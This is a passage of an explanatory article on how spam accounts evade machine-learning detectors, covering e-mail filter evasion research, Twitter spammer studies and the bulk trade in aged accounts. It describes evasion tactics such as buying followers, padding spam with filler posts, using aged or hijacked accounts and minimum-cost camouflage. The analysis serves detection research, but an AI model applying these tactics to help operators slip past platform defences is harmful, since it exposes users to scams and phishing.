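# How spam accounts evade machine-learning detectors by imitating ordinary users

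## How spam-account detectors work and what it means to evade them

A spam account is a social platform account whose operator uses it to send people unsolicited advertising, scams or malicious links. Large platforms have too many accounts for staff to inspect, so they rely on detectors. A detector is a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort things into classes) that labels an account, or sometimes a group of accounts, as spam or legitimate. Operators who lose accounts to a detector can respond by making their next accounts look more ordinary. Evasion means changing an account or its activity so that an already trained detector labels it legitimate. Researchers have studied evasion formally since 2004, at first for e-mail.

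Meta (2026) reported that it acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of daily active users. Not all of them send spam, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also counts a personal profile made for a pet as a fake account. But many, according to Meta, serve spam campaigns run for money.

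### From an account to a score

A detector takes as input a list of numbers describing an account. Each number measures a property, called a feature, such as the account's age or the share of its posts that contain links. Content features come from the text, links and hashtags of posts and profiles. Account-history features build up over time and include the account's age, number of posts and followers gained. An operator can rewrite a profile in a minute, but can only make an account older by waiting.

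Real detectors use many features. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that had by then run at Facebook for more than two years. It computes over 20,000 features per account from the account's surroundings, such as the average age of its friends or the properties of other accounts that came from the same internet address. The engineers had learned to distrust simpler features. One experimental model included a feature for whether the account had posted a web link. Spammers post links much more often than other people, so the feature came to dominate the model, which then flagged almost everyone who posted a link. The feature was also easy to evade, because a spammer who learned of it could put the web address inside a picture.

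Training a detector requires labelled examples, and accurate labels take a lot of work to produce. Facebook's reviewers look at hundreds of signals before they decide whether an account is abusive, and Xu and colleagues had 240,000 such judgements to train on. They added more than 30 million labels that took less work, drawn from user reports, hand-written rules and the signatures of known attacks. When reviewers checked a sample of these additional labels, they confirmed between 90% and 95% of them.

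How the examples become a rule depends on the type of classifier. The simplest type is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total, the score, with a threshold. Training means choosing the weights so that the spam accounts among the examples mostly score high and the legitimate ones mostly score low. Take an invented detector with three features:

score = 4u + 0.5r − 0.4a

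Here u is the share of the account's posts that contain links, r is the number of accounts it follows for each follower it has, and a is its age in years. The detector flags any account that scores above 2.

Two accounts that each have as many followers as accounts they follow (r = 1) can have different limits on link posts if their ages differ. An account that is 0.1 years old, about five weeks, has a score of 4u + 0.5 − 0.04. It stays within the threshold if u is at most 0.385, meaning that no more than 38.5% of its posts contain links. A three-year-old account has a score of 4u + 0.5 − 1.2, so it can include links in up to 67.5% of its posts. Each additional year of age raises the limit by ten percentage points.

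The large weight on age protects legitimate accounts that otherwise look like spam. A small newspaper's account might be six years old, have ten followers for every account it follows, and post only links to its own articles. It scores 4 + 0.05 − 2.4 = 1.65 and passes. Without the age term it would score 4.05, and the detector would flag it. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would constrain the old spam account, but it would also flag the newspaper. Training produces this weight because most old accounts are legitimate, even though it also helps old spam accounts pass.

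At Facebook, age helped in another way. Recomputing thousands of features after every click takes too much computing power, so the system waits between checks, and it waits longer the more time an account has spent active. Xu and colleagues reason that a long-active account has already passed many checks and is less likely to be abusive. That is sensible on average, but it also means that a spam account that survives is checked less often.

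### Fraudulent, aged and hijacked accounts

Which features expose an account depends on how the operator obtained it. A fraudulent account is one that somebody registers to abuse or to sell for abuse. Scripts register many of these accounts in batches, so the accounts share an internet address or a device, which a detector that uses an account's surroundings can pick up.

An aged account is a fraudulent account that its operator leaves idle, or uses lightly, for months or years before it sends spam. The three-year-old account in the invented detector, with its allowance of 0.675, is an example. Its age is real, but it usually lacks other signs of ordinary use, such as friends who write back.

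A hijacked account is a real person's account that someone else has stolen access to and now controls. Its whole history is real, including its friends, and its registration was ordinary. If the thief takes over a six-year-old account with r = 1, the invented detector allows a link share of up to 0.975. Xu and colleagues treated hijacked accounts, which mostly result from malware or phishing, as a separate training task because they found that their behaviour and connections differed enough from those of fake accounts. The platform's remedy also differs, because the owner of a hijacked account wants it back.

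A social spambot is a spam account built to look like a real person when examined on its own, though a detector that compares accounts with one another may still find it. The term describes how the account looks, regardless of its origin.

### The e-mail filters of 2004

Spammers used the same kind of evasion earlier in e-mail. Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a linear classifier whose weights come from word counts. If a word appears in 20% of the spam in the training data and 1% of the legitimate mail, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 20. A word twice as common in legitimate mail halves the odds. The filter scores a message by adding the logarithms of these factors. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently of one another. Graham-Cumming (2004) pointed out in *spam classification breaker*, a post to a programmers'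 mailing list, that words more common in legitimate mail lower the spam score wherever they appear. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and add such words after it until the score drops below the threshold.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attempts to find words that would get spam past a Bayesian filter, both presented at a conference at MIT in 2004. One added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the messages got through. The other used feedback. Each message contained a remote image that revealed when it had reached the reader, and a second Bayesian classifier was trained on the words in the messages that arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this classifier had identified a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. Blocking remote images was enough to stop this method.

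An educated guess can also work against some filters. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a conference paper of the same year, Wittel and Wu took one short spam message that two filters both caught and produced 1,000 variants of it for each number of added words. With 100 words added from a list of common English words, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. With 100 words from a general dictionary, it passed none but was unsure about 978. The other filter, CRM114, let nothing through in either case. Graham-Cumming reports a criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters rely on heavily. Even so, one of Wittel and Wu's observations also applies to accounts. The fooled filter did "exactly what it was designed to do" when it found many good features and few bad ones and labelled the message legitimate.

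Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains utility when a spam message passes the filter and loses utility for every feature it changes. Its best move is to find the altered message that the filter labels legitimate with the smallest loss of utility, which they call the minimum cost camouflage. If that loss exceeds the gain from a delivered message, the adversary does not make the changes.

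Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each delivered spam and lost 1 for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any camouflage and all 481 after words were added. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408. They then built a filter designed to account for the camouflage, and it missed 93 in the added-words test without blocking any legitimate mail. This result rests on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs and methods completely. When they let the game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words that helped the spammer in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers stopped using them, and the words then stopped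 being signs of spam.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how far a spammer could get without it. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that passes, and can send test messages to see which get through. The spammer aims to find a passing message whose cost is close to the minimum, which doesn't require full knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and attacked each using different word lists. The search failed to get started in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In more than half of the completed runs, the resulting message's cost was within 17% of the true minimum, and it was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of test messages ranged from 9,000 to 261,000 depending on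 the filter and the word list, though knowledge of the domain can reduce this number considerably.

With the full dictionary, the median disguise took 23 word changes against Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter but only 10 against their maximum-entropy model. They attributed the difference to the maximum-entropy model having more features with very large weights. A spammer who finds a few of those features needs few other changes. Facebook's experimental model had a more extreme form of the same defect, because a single feature for links dominated it.

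### The cheapest account that passes

The problem carries over from messages to accounts. Let x be the feature list of the account that the operator would ideally run, x′ the feature list after changes, and C(x, x′) the cost of the changes. The operator wants to

minimise C(x, x′)

subject to: the detector labels x′ legitimate, and the account with features x′ still delivers spam.

The second condition rules out the trivial solution, which is to stop spamming. In the e-mail papers it sits inside the costs. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter a message until it no longer helps to sell the product, and Lowd and Meek would expect the product's name to be more expensive to remove than most other words. They use a cost that adds up over features,

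C(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the price of moving feature i by one unit.

Suppose an operator facing the invented detector has a five-week-old account with r = 1 and wants links in 80% of its posts. The score is 3.2 + 0.5 − 0.04 = 3.66, so the operator has to lower it by 1.66. The operator could cut the link share by 0.415 or use an account that is 4.15 years older. Say that giving up ten percentage points of link posts costs 1 in lost business, which makes the price of u equal to 10 per unit, and that accounts on sale cost 0.5 more for each year of age. Cutting links would then cost 4.15 and the extra age about 2.08, so the operator buys the older account.

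Lowd and Meek show that this pattern is general. When the detector and the costs are both linear and the features can take any value, the cheapest plan changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. That ratio is 4/10 = 0.4 for links and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for age. If a year of age cost more than 1, links would have the higher ratio and the operator would cut links instead. How well the detector resists evasion therefore depends partly on the market price of old accounts, which is not part of the detector.

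Real features have limits. The follow ratio r cannot fall below zero, so lowering it removes at most 0.5 from the score, which is not enough to close the gap. The easiest plan may therefore combine several changes, and if the detector is not linear, the operator needs a search algorithm to find that plan. The operator must also be able to make the changes on a real account. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describe this as a general difficulty in security, because a change that looks fine as a row of numbers can be impossible to carry out. To raise an account's follower count to 500, for example, an operator needs 500 accounts to follow it, and those accounts have features of their own.

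Much of what operators do is mimicry, which means evading detection by moving an account's features towards the values typical of legitimate accounts. Mimicry requires a fair idea of what ordinary users look like, but no knowledge of the detector. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually by a search procedure, so that a classifier gets it wrong while the input still serves the attacker. It only has to cross the classifier's threshold, so it may not resemble an ordinary account. Real attackers don't always use search procedures to make adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had been unsure about and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

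### Poisoning and drift

Poisoning corrupts the data a detector trains on, so that it learns the wrong rule, while evasion leaves the detector unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment. Usage was looser twenty years ago, and "poisoning" in the title of Graham-Cumming's article covers the added-word tricks described above, most of which now count as evasion.

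The same article does describe one experiment that counts as poisoning as defined here. The filter retrained itself on every message it received, using its own labels. Graham-Cumming sent it spam messages that each consisted only of a random eight-letter string. The filter correctly labelled them spam and learned from them, and each new string lowered the spam probability it assigned to real spam words. The detection rate fell from 99.80% to under 97%. It took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, so nobody would do this for profit, and deleting rare words from the filter's memory would undo the effect.

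Facebook's training examples came from less than 2% of its accounts, and Xu and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to create thousands of accounts for some of them to enter the training data as legitimate examples. Getting into the smaller set that human reviewers label would take tens of thousands, and creating accounts on that scale is easy to notice.

Drift is a change over time in how spam or legitimate accounts look, which makes a trained detector less accurate. It can happen even when spammers change nothing. If ordinary people began sharing twice as many links, the invented detector would flag more of them. Evasion also causes drift, since spam accounts look different once their operators adapt, and it can be hard to tell from a falling detection rate alone whether evasion is the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy because, as Dalvi and colleagues point out,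 methods for coping with drift allow the data to change over time but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier itself.

In their experiments, filters trained on the linguistics mail and tested on an unrelated collection did only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection. But up to 20 chosen words per message reduced the share of spam that an ordinary filter caught from four in five to none. Retraining helps in both cases, and Graham-Cumming recommends doing it regularly. Against an opponent who reacts, it has to continue indefinitely. Researchers have since measured drift in deployed detectors too.

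### Counting what a detector misses

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of spam accounts that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly labels spam. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that it labels correctly, and it is the least useful of the three for measuring how much damage evasion does.

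Suppose that 5% of 1,000,000 accounts are spam. This share is in line with Meta's recent figure for fake accounts and with the figure for abusive accounts in Xu and colleagues' 2021 conference slides, which was 5% of monthly active users. Suppose also that the detector has a false positive rate of 0.4%, and that evasion lowers its detection rate from 85% to 60%.

| | Before evasion | After evasion |
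|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 85% | 60% |
| Spam accounts caught | 42,500 | 30,000 |
| Spam accounts missed | 7,500 | 20,000 |
| Legitimate accounts wrongly labelled spam | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| Precision | 91.8% | 88.8% |

The number of undetected spam accounts rises from 7,500 to 20,000, but accuracy drops by only 1.3 percentage points because 95% of the accounts are legitimate and the detector still classifies nearly all of those correctly. A detector that labelled every account legitimate would be 95% accurate. In the real case of the linguistics mail, the filter caught no spam after the camouflage, but its accuracy was still 83%.

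Precision, in the last row, is the share of flagged accounts that are spam. Platforms care about it because it reflects how often they punish innocent users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook for all enforcement against accounts and posts. But precision barely reflects evasion either, because an account that evades the detector is not among the flagged ones. To find out what a detector misses, someone has to check accounts that it passed. Facebook had reviewers label 20,000 randomly chosen users a day, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive even with all defences running.

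A detection rate means little without its false positive rate, because lowering a detector's threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate users. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. The same setting would flag 95,000 innocent users among the million accounts above. Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") as a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random spam account above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

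The AUC can also hide differences between detectors, because it averages over thresholds that no platform would use. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their detector on accounts that had already slipped past Facebook's earlier defences. The AUCs were 0.89 and 0.90. But when the threshold was set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, the first version caught 22% of the abusive accounts and the second caught 50%. On a random sample of all Facebook accounts, including those that the other defences would have caught anyway, the second version caught 98% at the same precision.

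## Bought followers and diluted spam on Twitter, 2010 to 2013

Much of the early research on spam accounts used Twitter, now called X, because its posts and follower lists were public and easy to collect in bulk. Twitter attracted spammers because a user can follow a stranger without asking, and at the time the stranger received an e-mail with a link to the new follower's profile. By following thousands of people, a spammer could get some of them to look at a page of links, and anyone who followed back would see all the spammer's later posts.

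### The first Twitter detectors

Lee, Caverlee and Webb (2010), in *Uncovering Social Spammers*, set up honeypots, which are accounts made only to attract spammers and record what they do. In August and September 2009, their Twitter honeypots collected data on 500 users. Their detector, built from this data, used an account's age, its posts per day, its ratio of accounts followed to followers, and the share of followed accounts that followed it back. It also used the links, user names and repeated wording in the last 20 posts. On a small test set of 104 legitimate users, 61 spammers and 107 "promoters", the best classifier classified 89% of accounts correctly, with a false positive rate of 5.7%. Account age, the words of the posts and the number of links per post separated the classes best, while the follow ratio was among the weakest features.

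Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna, in *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks* (2010), ran 300 honeypot profiles on each of Facebook, MySpace and Twitter for about a year. On Twitter, 361 of the 397 accounts that followed the profiles belonged to spammers, while only 173 of the 3,831 friend requests on Facebook came from spammers. Their detector, which relied on features such as the follow ratio, the share of posts with links and the similarity of posts, found 15,857 spam accounts that Twitter then suspended. Wang's *Don't Follow Me* (2010) used a count of duplicate posts and a "reputation score", which is an account's followers divided by the sum of its followers and the accounts it follows. About 89% of the accounts it flagged were spam. Benevenuto and colleagues (2010) used the most features of the three, with 62 that included hashtags per word and the use of typical spam words.

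Apart from account age, an operator could change nearly everything these detectors measured, either by posting differently or by finding more followers.

### Finding 2,060 spammers

In *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011), Yang, Harkreader and Gu examined how many spammers such detectors missed and why. They published a larger version in 2013 as *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*. Harkreader's master's thesis, *Playing Hide-and-Seek with Spammers* (2012), covers the same project and explains some steps more fully.

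Yang and colleagues started from 20 accounts that had just posted, collected those accounts' followers and everyone they followed, and then repeated this with 20 new accounts. They gathered 485,721 accounts and 14.4 million posts, up to 40 per account. A post counted as spam only if it linked to a malicious or phishing page. To find such links, they checked Google's blacklist and opened the pages in a real browser on a virtual machine to see whether a visit tampered with files or processes. They found 3,051 accounts with at least one bad link using the blacklist and 9,634 using the browser. An innocent user may post a bad link by accident, so they kept only the 2,933 accounts with bad links in more than 10% of the collected posts. Two people then judged each account, and a third settled disagreements. Harkreader told the judges to assume innocence unless the malicious intent was obvious.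 The judges confirmed 2,060 of the accounts as spammers.

Under this definition, an account that posted nothing but advertising counted as spam only if its links were malicious. The count of 2,060 is therefore a minimum, and the accounts used as legitimate examples probably included some spammers.

### Four tactics

Yang and colleagues describe four ways in which spammers could defeat the older features. Two of them concern the profile.

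The first tactic was to gain followers. An operator could buy them, swap them through exchange sites, or register extra accounts to follow the spam account. Eight websites sold followers for 0.49 to 4.9 cents each. Followers improved an account's follow ratio and reputation score. They also helped it get past Twitter's limit of following 2,000 others, which an account could exceed only if it had enough followers itself. The second tactic was to post more, usually with software, because a long record of posts made an account look active and established.

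The other two tactics concern content. Spammers mixed in normal posts, which they wrote themselves, copied from other users or filled with meaningless words. One account in the data posted famous quotations between links to phishing and scam sites. An account with only ten spam posts, each containing a link, has a link share of 100%, and adding thirty quotations lowers it to 25%. Spammers also varied the wording of their spam. One account used three different phrasings to invite people to sign up for a service that collected their e-mail addresses. Varying the wording defeats a count of exact duplicates but works less well against a similarity measure, because the versions tend to share words.

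### What the older features missed

In 2011 Yang and colleagues reran three of the four detectors on 500 of the spammers and 5,000 other accounts. Detection rates ranged from 51% for Wang's features to 73% for Lee and colleagues' features, and a new set of features reached 85%. The 2013 version added the detector of Benevenuto and colleagues and used all 2,060 spammers with 20,000 other accounts. The older feature sets caught between 61% and 78% of the spammers. Wang's set again caught the fewest, which Yang and colleagues attributed to its reliance on exact duplicates.

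The new set combined eight older features with ten new ones. The results below come from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and Decorate, which combines several classifiers trained to differ from one another.

| Features and classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benevenuto and colleagues, random forest | 78% | 0.6% |
| Eight older features, random forest | 73.7% | 1.3% |
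| Eight older and ten new, random forest | 84.8% | 0.4% |
| Eight older and ten new, Decorate | 85.4% | 1.2% |

Adding the ten features to the random forest cut the number of missed spammers from about 540 to 313 and wrongly flagged accounts from about 260 to 80.

The rerun does not measure how much the detectors of 2010 had lost to evasion. Yang and colleagues retrained every feature set on the new data, splitting the accounts into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. The spammers they missed were those that the features could not separate from ordinary accounts even after retraining. A detector still using its 2010 weights might have missed more. The older studies' own results cannot serve as a baseline either, because those studies defined spam differently and used other mixtures of accounts. The mixture alone makes a large difference. When Yang and colleagues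 trained and tested on equal numbers of spammers and other accounts, their detection rate was 94.7%, with a false positive rate of 5.3%. With ten other accounts per spammer, the rates were 85.3% and 0.3%.

Yang and colleagues also tried the detector on 3,500 fresh, unlabelled accounts. It flagged 70. On inspection, 37 of these posted spam, 25 were advertisers and 8 were neither. They report a success rate of 88.6%, which counts the advertisers as hits. Under the stricter definition they used to label the training data, the figure is at most 53%. They did not check the 3,430 accounts that passed, so the detection rate in this more realistic test is unknown.

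### Ten features meant to resist imitation

Yang and colleagues wanted features that a spammer could change only by spending a lot of money or giving up the methods that made spamming profitable. Most of the ten features therefore depend on other people's accounts or on the use of software.

Three features describe an account's place in the follow graph, the network in which each account is a point and each follow a link. The local clustering coefficient measures how many of an account's neighbours are linked to one another:

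LC(v) = 2|eᵥ| / (Kᵥ(Kᵥ − 1)),

where Kᵥ is the number of neighbours of account v and |eᵥ| the number of links among them. With four neighbours there are six possible pairs, so three links give a coefficient of 0.5. An ordinary user follows friends and colleagues who often know each other, while a spammer follows strangers who mostly do not. An operator could raise the coefficient by choosing connected victims, but this takes effort and leaves fewer people to target. There is a weakness in how Yang and colleagues measured it, however. The reasoning is about the accounts that a spammer follows, but they computed the coefficient from its followers, which are for sale.

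An account's betweenness centrality is the share of shortest paths between other accounts that run through it. An account that follows thousands of unconnected strangers scores high because it creates short paths between them. The third graph feature is the share of followed accounts that follow back. About 70% of the spammers had a share below 20%, but so did about half of all accounts, so the feature only loosely separates the two groups. The average on Twitter was 22.1%, so a spammer who followed 2,000 accounts would need about 442 of them to follow back to match it. Harkreader points out that each account followed because it is certain to follow back leaves one fewer place for a potential victim.

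The three neighbour features describe the accounts that a user follows. Two are averages, one of those accounts' follower counts and the other of their post counts, and a spammer can raise both by following a few celebrities. The third divides the number of accounts followed by the median number of followers those accounts have. Suppose a spammer follows 2,000 people with 100 followers each, for a ratio of 20. If the spammer swaps ten of them for celebrities with a million followers each, the mean rises from 100 to about 5,100 but the median stays at 100. To raise the median, the spammer would have to replace about half of the followed accounts with popular ones, which are poor targets for spam.

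Three automation features use a label that Twitter attached to posts from unregistered programs. They measure the share of an account's posts that carry the label, how many of the labelled posts contain links, and how similar the labelled posts are to one another. These features are an obstacle for an operator with many accounts, who can hardly post by hand. If a detector tolerated one automated post in ten, an operator who wanted 100 automated spam posts from each of 50 accounts would have to add 45,000 posts through the website. But operators might avoid this obstacle by using registered programs. The tenth feature, the number of accounts followed per day since the account was created, is easy to lower by following people more slowly.

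All of these accounts had been active before anyone published the ten features, so their operators had no reason to disguise those features. The 85% detection rate therefore applies to spammers who had not yet had a chance to respond.

### Cost minus profit

To compare features, Yang and colleagues defined the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F),

where C(F) is what it costs a spammer to get past the feature and P(F) is the profit from the spamming that this makes possible. If R(F) is well above zero, evasion does not pay.

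For the follow ratio, let N be the number of accounts the spammer wants to follow, T the highest ratio of accounts followed to followers that the detector accepts, c the price of a follower and p the profit from each account followed. The spammer needs N/T followers, so

R = (N/T)c − Np = N(c/T − p).

If N = 2,000 and T = 1, the spammer has to buy 2,000 followers, which costs between $9.80 and $98 at the listed prices. The paper's own estimate is $50. The second form of the equation shows that evasion is profitable whenever following one more person is worth more than c/T, here between 0.49 and 4.9 cents, no matter how many accounts the spammer follows.

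The profit is much harder to estimate. Harkreader supposes that one in 1,000 people followed becomes a victim and that identity theft can bring in thousands of dollars per victim. At $1,000 per victim, p is $1 and R is −$1,902 even with the most expensive followers. At $10 per victim, p is one cent, and R is −$10.20 with the cheapest followers but +$78 with the most expensive, so whether buying followers is profitable depends on the seller's price.

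The same approach shows why diluting spam is easy. If a detector accepts links in at most 10% of posts, each spam post needs nine harmless ones, which software can produce for almost nothing. Followers are less likely to notice a spam post among nine others, a drawback that Harkreader adds but the joint papers leave out of this formula.

Yang and colleagues sorted the features into three grades. The 2013 table lists 25 features, although the text gives the total as 24 and divides them slightly differently.

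| Rating | Features |
|---|---|
| High (4) | Account age; betweenness centrality; clustering coefficient; accounts followed relative to their median followers |
| Medium (6) | Follow ratio; reputation score; share of followed accounts that follow back; the three automation features |
| Low (15) | Numbers of followers, accounts followed, posts and mutual links; shares of links, unique links, hashtags and replies; similar posts, duplicates and spam words; neighbours' average followers and average posts; following rate and posting rate |

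The grades are judgements, since most of the formulas are never filled in with numbers. The follow ratio is rated medium even though the text concludes that a spammer can evade it cheaply. Harkreader's thesis describes the link share as "fairly robust" because dilution hurts profits, but rates it low in the table. Yang and colleagues call the model a first attempt and say that a better one would need data on what spammers earn and what losing an account costs them.

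Age has a high rating because an operator who does not want to wait has to buy an old account, which Yang and colleagues expected to be very expensive. They cited a bid of $1,550 for one account with more than 1,390 followers. A single bid is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much of the account's value came from its age rather than its audience or name. Harkreader also counts the months of waiting as a real burden on the operator. Researchers who studied account sellers from 2012 onwards found aged accounts on sale in bulk, which weakens the case for the high rating.

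Even with accurate prices, R(F) would not predict how many spammers escape a detector, because it omits the feature's weight in the detector, which is the other half of Lowd and Meek's ratio. It also treats features one at a time, although buying followers changes the follower count, the follow ratio and the reputation score together. Later work on adversarial examples treated combined changes more formally.

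A feature that is hard to evade may still do little to identify spammers. Yang and colleagues ranked the 18 features in their detector by three measures of usefulness. The ratio based on median followers, one of the four features rated high for difficulty of evasion, came 16th or 17th on all three, and betweenness centrality came 17th or 18th on two. The share of automated posts, rated only medium, came first on two measures and third on the other. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from features that a determined operator could evade.

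### Did the missed spammers imitate anyone?

Yang and colleagues compared the spammers missed by the older detectors with all 2,060 spammers and with all the accounts in the crawl. The missed spammers were closer to the general population than to other spammers in follower count and follow ratio. They had also posted much more than spammers in general. Yang and colleagues concluded that many spammers gain followers and post more to look legitimate.

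The comparison cannot establish this, because a detector that uses follower counts will tend to miss spammers with ordinary follower counts, however they got them. If the follower counts of 1,000 spammers vary purely by luck, and a detector flags every account with fewer than 50 followers, all the spammers it misses will have at least 50, though none of them tried to evade anything. Harkreader defines an "evasive spammer" as any spammer that a detector classifies as normal, so these spammers would count as evasive by definition.

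Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their spammers may include hijacked accounts, so some of the missed accounts may not have needed to imitate ordinary users. It is also unclear whether spammers who bought followers did so to evade detectors, since followers also extend the reach of a post, impress human readers and raise Twitter's limit on how many accounts a user can follow.

The timing raises a similar doubt. In 2009, before any of the four detectors was published, honeypots run by Lee and colleagues caught promoters who mixed spam with innocuous posts, and "friend infiltrators", who behaved normally until they had collected followers and then began to spam. These spammers may have been reacting to Twitter's enforcement or to users' suspicions, but they cannot have been reacting to the published detectors.

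The follower shops and the individual accounts that posted quotations or reworded offers are better evidence that spammers used the tactics deliberately. They don't show how common the tactics were, or how many of the several hundred missed spammers escaped detection because of them. Finding out would have required following the same accounts over time, or changing accounts experimentally to see whether the detector's decision changed.

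### Saudi Twitter in late 2014

El-Mawass and Alaboodi (2015), in *Hunting for Spammers*, studied spammers who worked quite differently. They collected posts from seven hashtags that trended in Saudi Arabia in November and December 2014. They had chosen one of these, about the national football team's failure, because it was likely to attract spammers. They classified roughly 5,000 of its posts by hand and found that about three quarters were spam, which they defined as posts that were out of context, such as an advertisement under an unrelated hashtag.

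Almost 80% of the spam posts contained no link. A seller of bags, for example, could post a picture and leave the contact details in the profile. El-Mawass and Alaboodi also ran the links from 5,000 Arabic spam posts through Google's blacklist, which had helped Yang and colleagues find their spammers, but it flagged none of them.

Arabic spammers used familiar tactics with some local variations. Automated accounts padded their spam with prayers, jokes and sayings, some taken from libraries of thousands of ready-made posts. Some spammers used aged accounts, whose long idle period also lowered their average posting rate, so El-Mawass and Alaboodi added a feature that measured the rate over only the last 200 posts. To get past duplicate checks, spammers added random letters or a running number to the same text. El-Mawass and Alaboodi found no reworded duplicates, and suspected this was because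 Arabic lacked the automatic rewriting tools available in English.

Spammers who relied on one hashtag could also hide it among others they used only once. El-Mawass and Alaboodi used a diversity index from ecology to detect this, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of hashtag uses that go to hashtag i. An account that uses one hashtag 147 times and 20 others once each has 21 different hashtags, but its index is only 1.29, close to the value of 1 for an account with a single hashtag.

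When El-Mawass and Alaboodi selected the most informative features for their own detector, they excluded follower counts and ratios, account age, number of posts and average similarity of posts. They attributed the weakness of these features to evasion through bought followers, idle or hijacked accounts and harmless filler posts. This is plausible because they saw several of these tactics in the data, but they had no earlier Saudi sample to show that the same features had once worked. They also trained detectors on the new data using the feature sets of Benevenuto, Stringhini and Wang. The set from Benevenuto and colleagues, which includes many content features, performed about as well as their own, and the other two did clearly worse. They expected the original detectors, with their old weights, to do worse still.

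The Saudi accounts also weaken the case for the graph features. Yang and colleagues had assumed that spammers must follow many strangers to be seen, which gives them an unusual position in the network. But a spammer who reaches people through a trending hashtag does not need to follow any of them. El-Mawass and Alaboodi found that spammers instead followed and reposted one another to gain credibility. These links would raise their clustering coefficient towards that of a group of friends. The links also made the group easier to find, so El-Mawass and Alaboodi designed their system to check the followers and reposters of each spammer it caught.

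## Aged accounts sold in bulk, from 2012

Yang and colleagues had rated account age as hard to evade partly because they expected old accounts to be expensive. In June 2012 another group of researchers began buying Twitter accounts in bulk. Sellers had registered many of these accounts weeks or months earlier and charged a few cents for each.

### Why age protects an account

Platforms disable new accounts on weak evidence but wait for much stronger evidence against old ones, to limit the harm to legitimate users (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*). Suppose that one new account in five is spam but only one three-year-old account in a hundred, and that a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of spam by 20. The new account's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, an 83% chance of spam. The old account's odds rise from 1:99 to about 1:5, a 17% chance. A platform that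 disabled old accounts on this evidence would disable about five legitimate users for every spammer. Operators who send spam from aged accounts benefit from the caution meant to protect those users.

Age also helps because most detectors of the time flagged accounts only after abuse, such as posting a spam link or making hundreds of new connections in a short period. A seller can store thousands of idle accounts because they show no activity for these detectors to measure.

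*The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (Thomas, 2013) examined spam accounts that Twitter had suspended. Twitter had caught 77% of them within a day of their first post and 92% within three days. Only 12% had stayed idle for more than a week before posting. That figure may understate how common aged accounts were, because the sample leaves out every account that Twitter failed to catch, and if ageing works, aged accounts should be overrepresented among those.

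### Buying from 27 sellers

With Twitter's permission, Thomas and colleagues bought accounts roughly every two weeks until April 2013. They found 27 sellers through search engines, forums and freelance job sites. Including replacements for duplicates, they received 121,027 accounts at prices from $0.01 to $0.20, with a median of $0.04. Sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day. No seller they tracked over time raised its price by more than three cents, and the researchers took the steady prices as a sign that Twitter's defences put little pressure on the trade.

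Some sellers cheated their customers. One tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times. The researchers had deliberately left the passwords unchanged, and 6% of the accounts later began to post or follow people, which meant the seller had resold them to somebody else.

The median account was 31 days old when it was sold. One seller's accounts had a median age of 323 days, while a few sellers registered accounts to order and delivered them less than a day old. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that stayed idle after purchase. It could catch an idle account only through its links to other accounts, for example when it suspended a group of active spam accounts and found others registered from the same internet addresses. Sellers who hid these links better therefore lost fewer accounts. Twitter suspended 57% of the idle accounts from sellers on one freelance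 site, who often reused addresses, but only 5% of those from sellers with their own web shops.

The larger sellers had a great many addresses. To estimate how many a seller could use in a day, Thomas and colleagues took batches of more than 300 accounts that the seller had registered within 24 hours. They split each batch into an earlier and a later half and counted the addresses that appeared in both. If the halves used m and c addresses and had r in common, the estimated total is

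N = (m + 1)(c + 1)/(r + 1) − 1.

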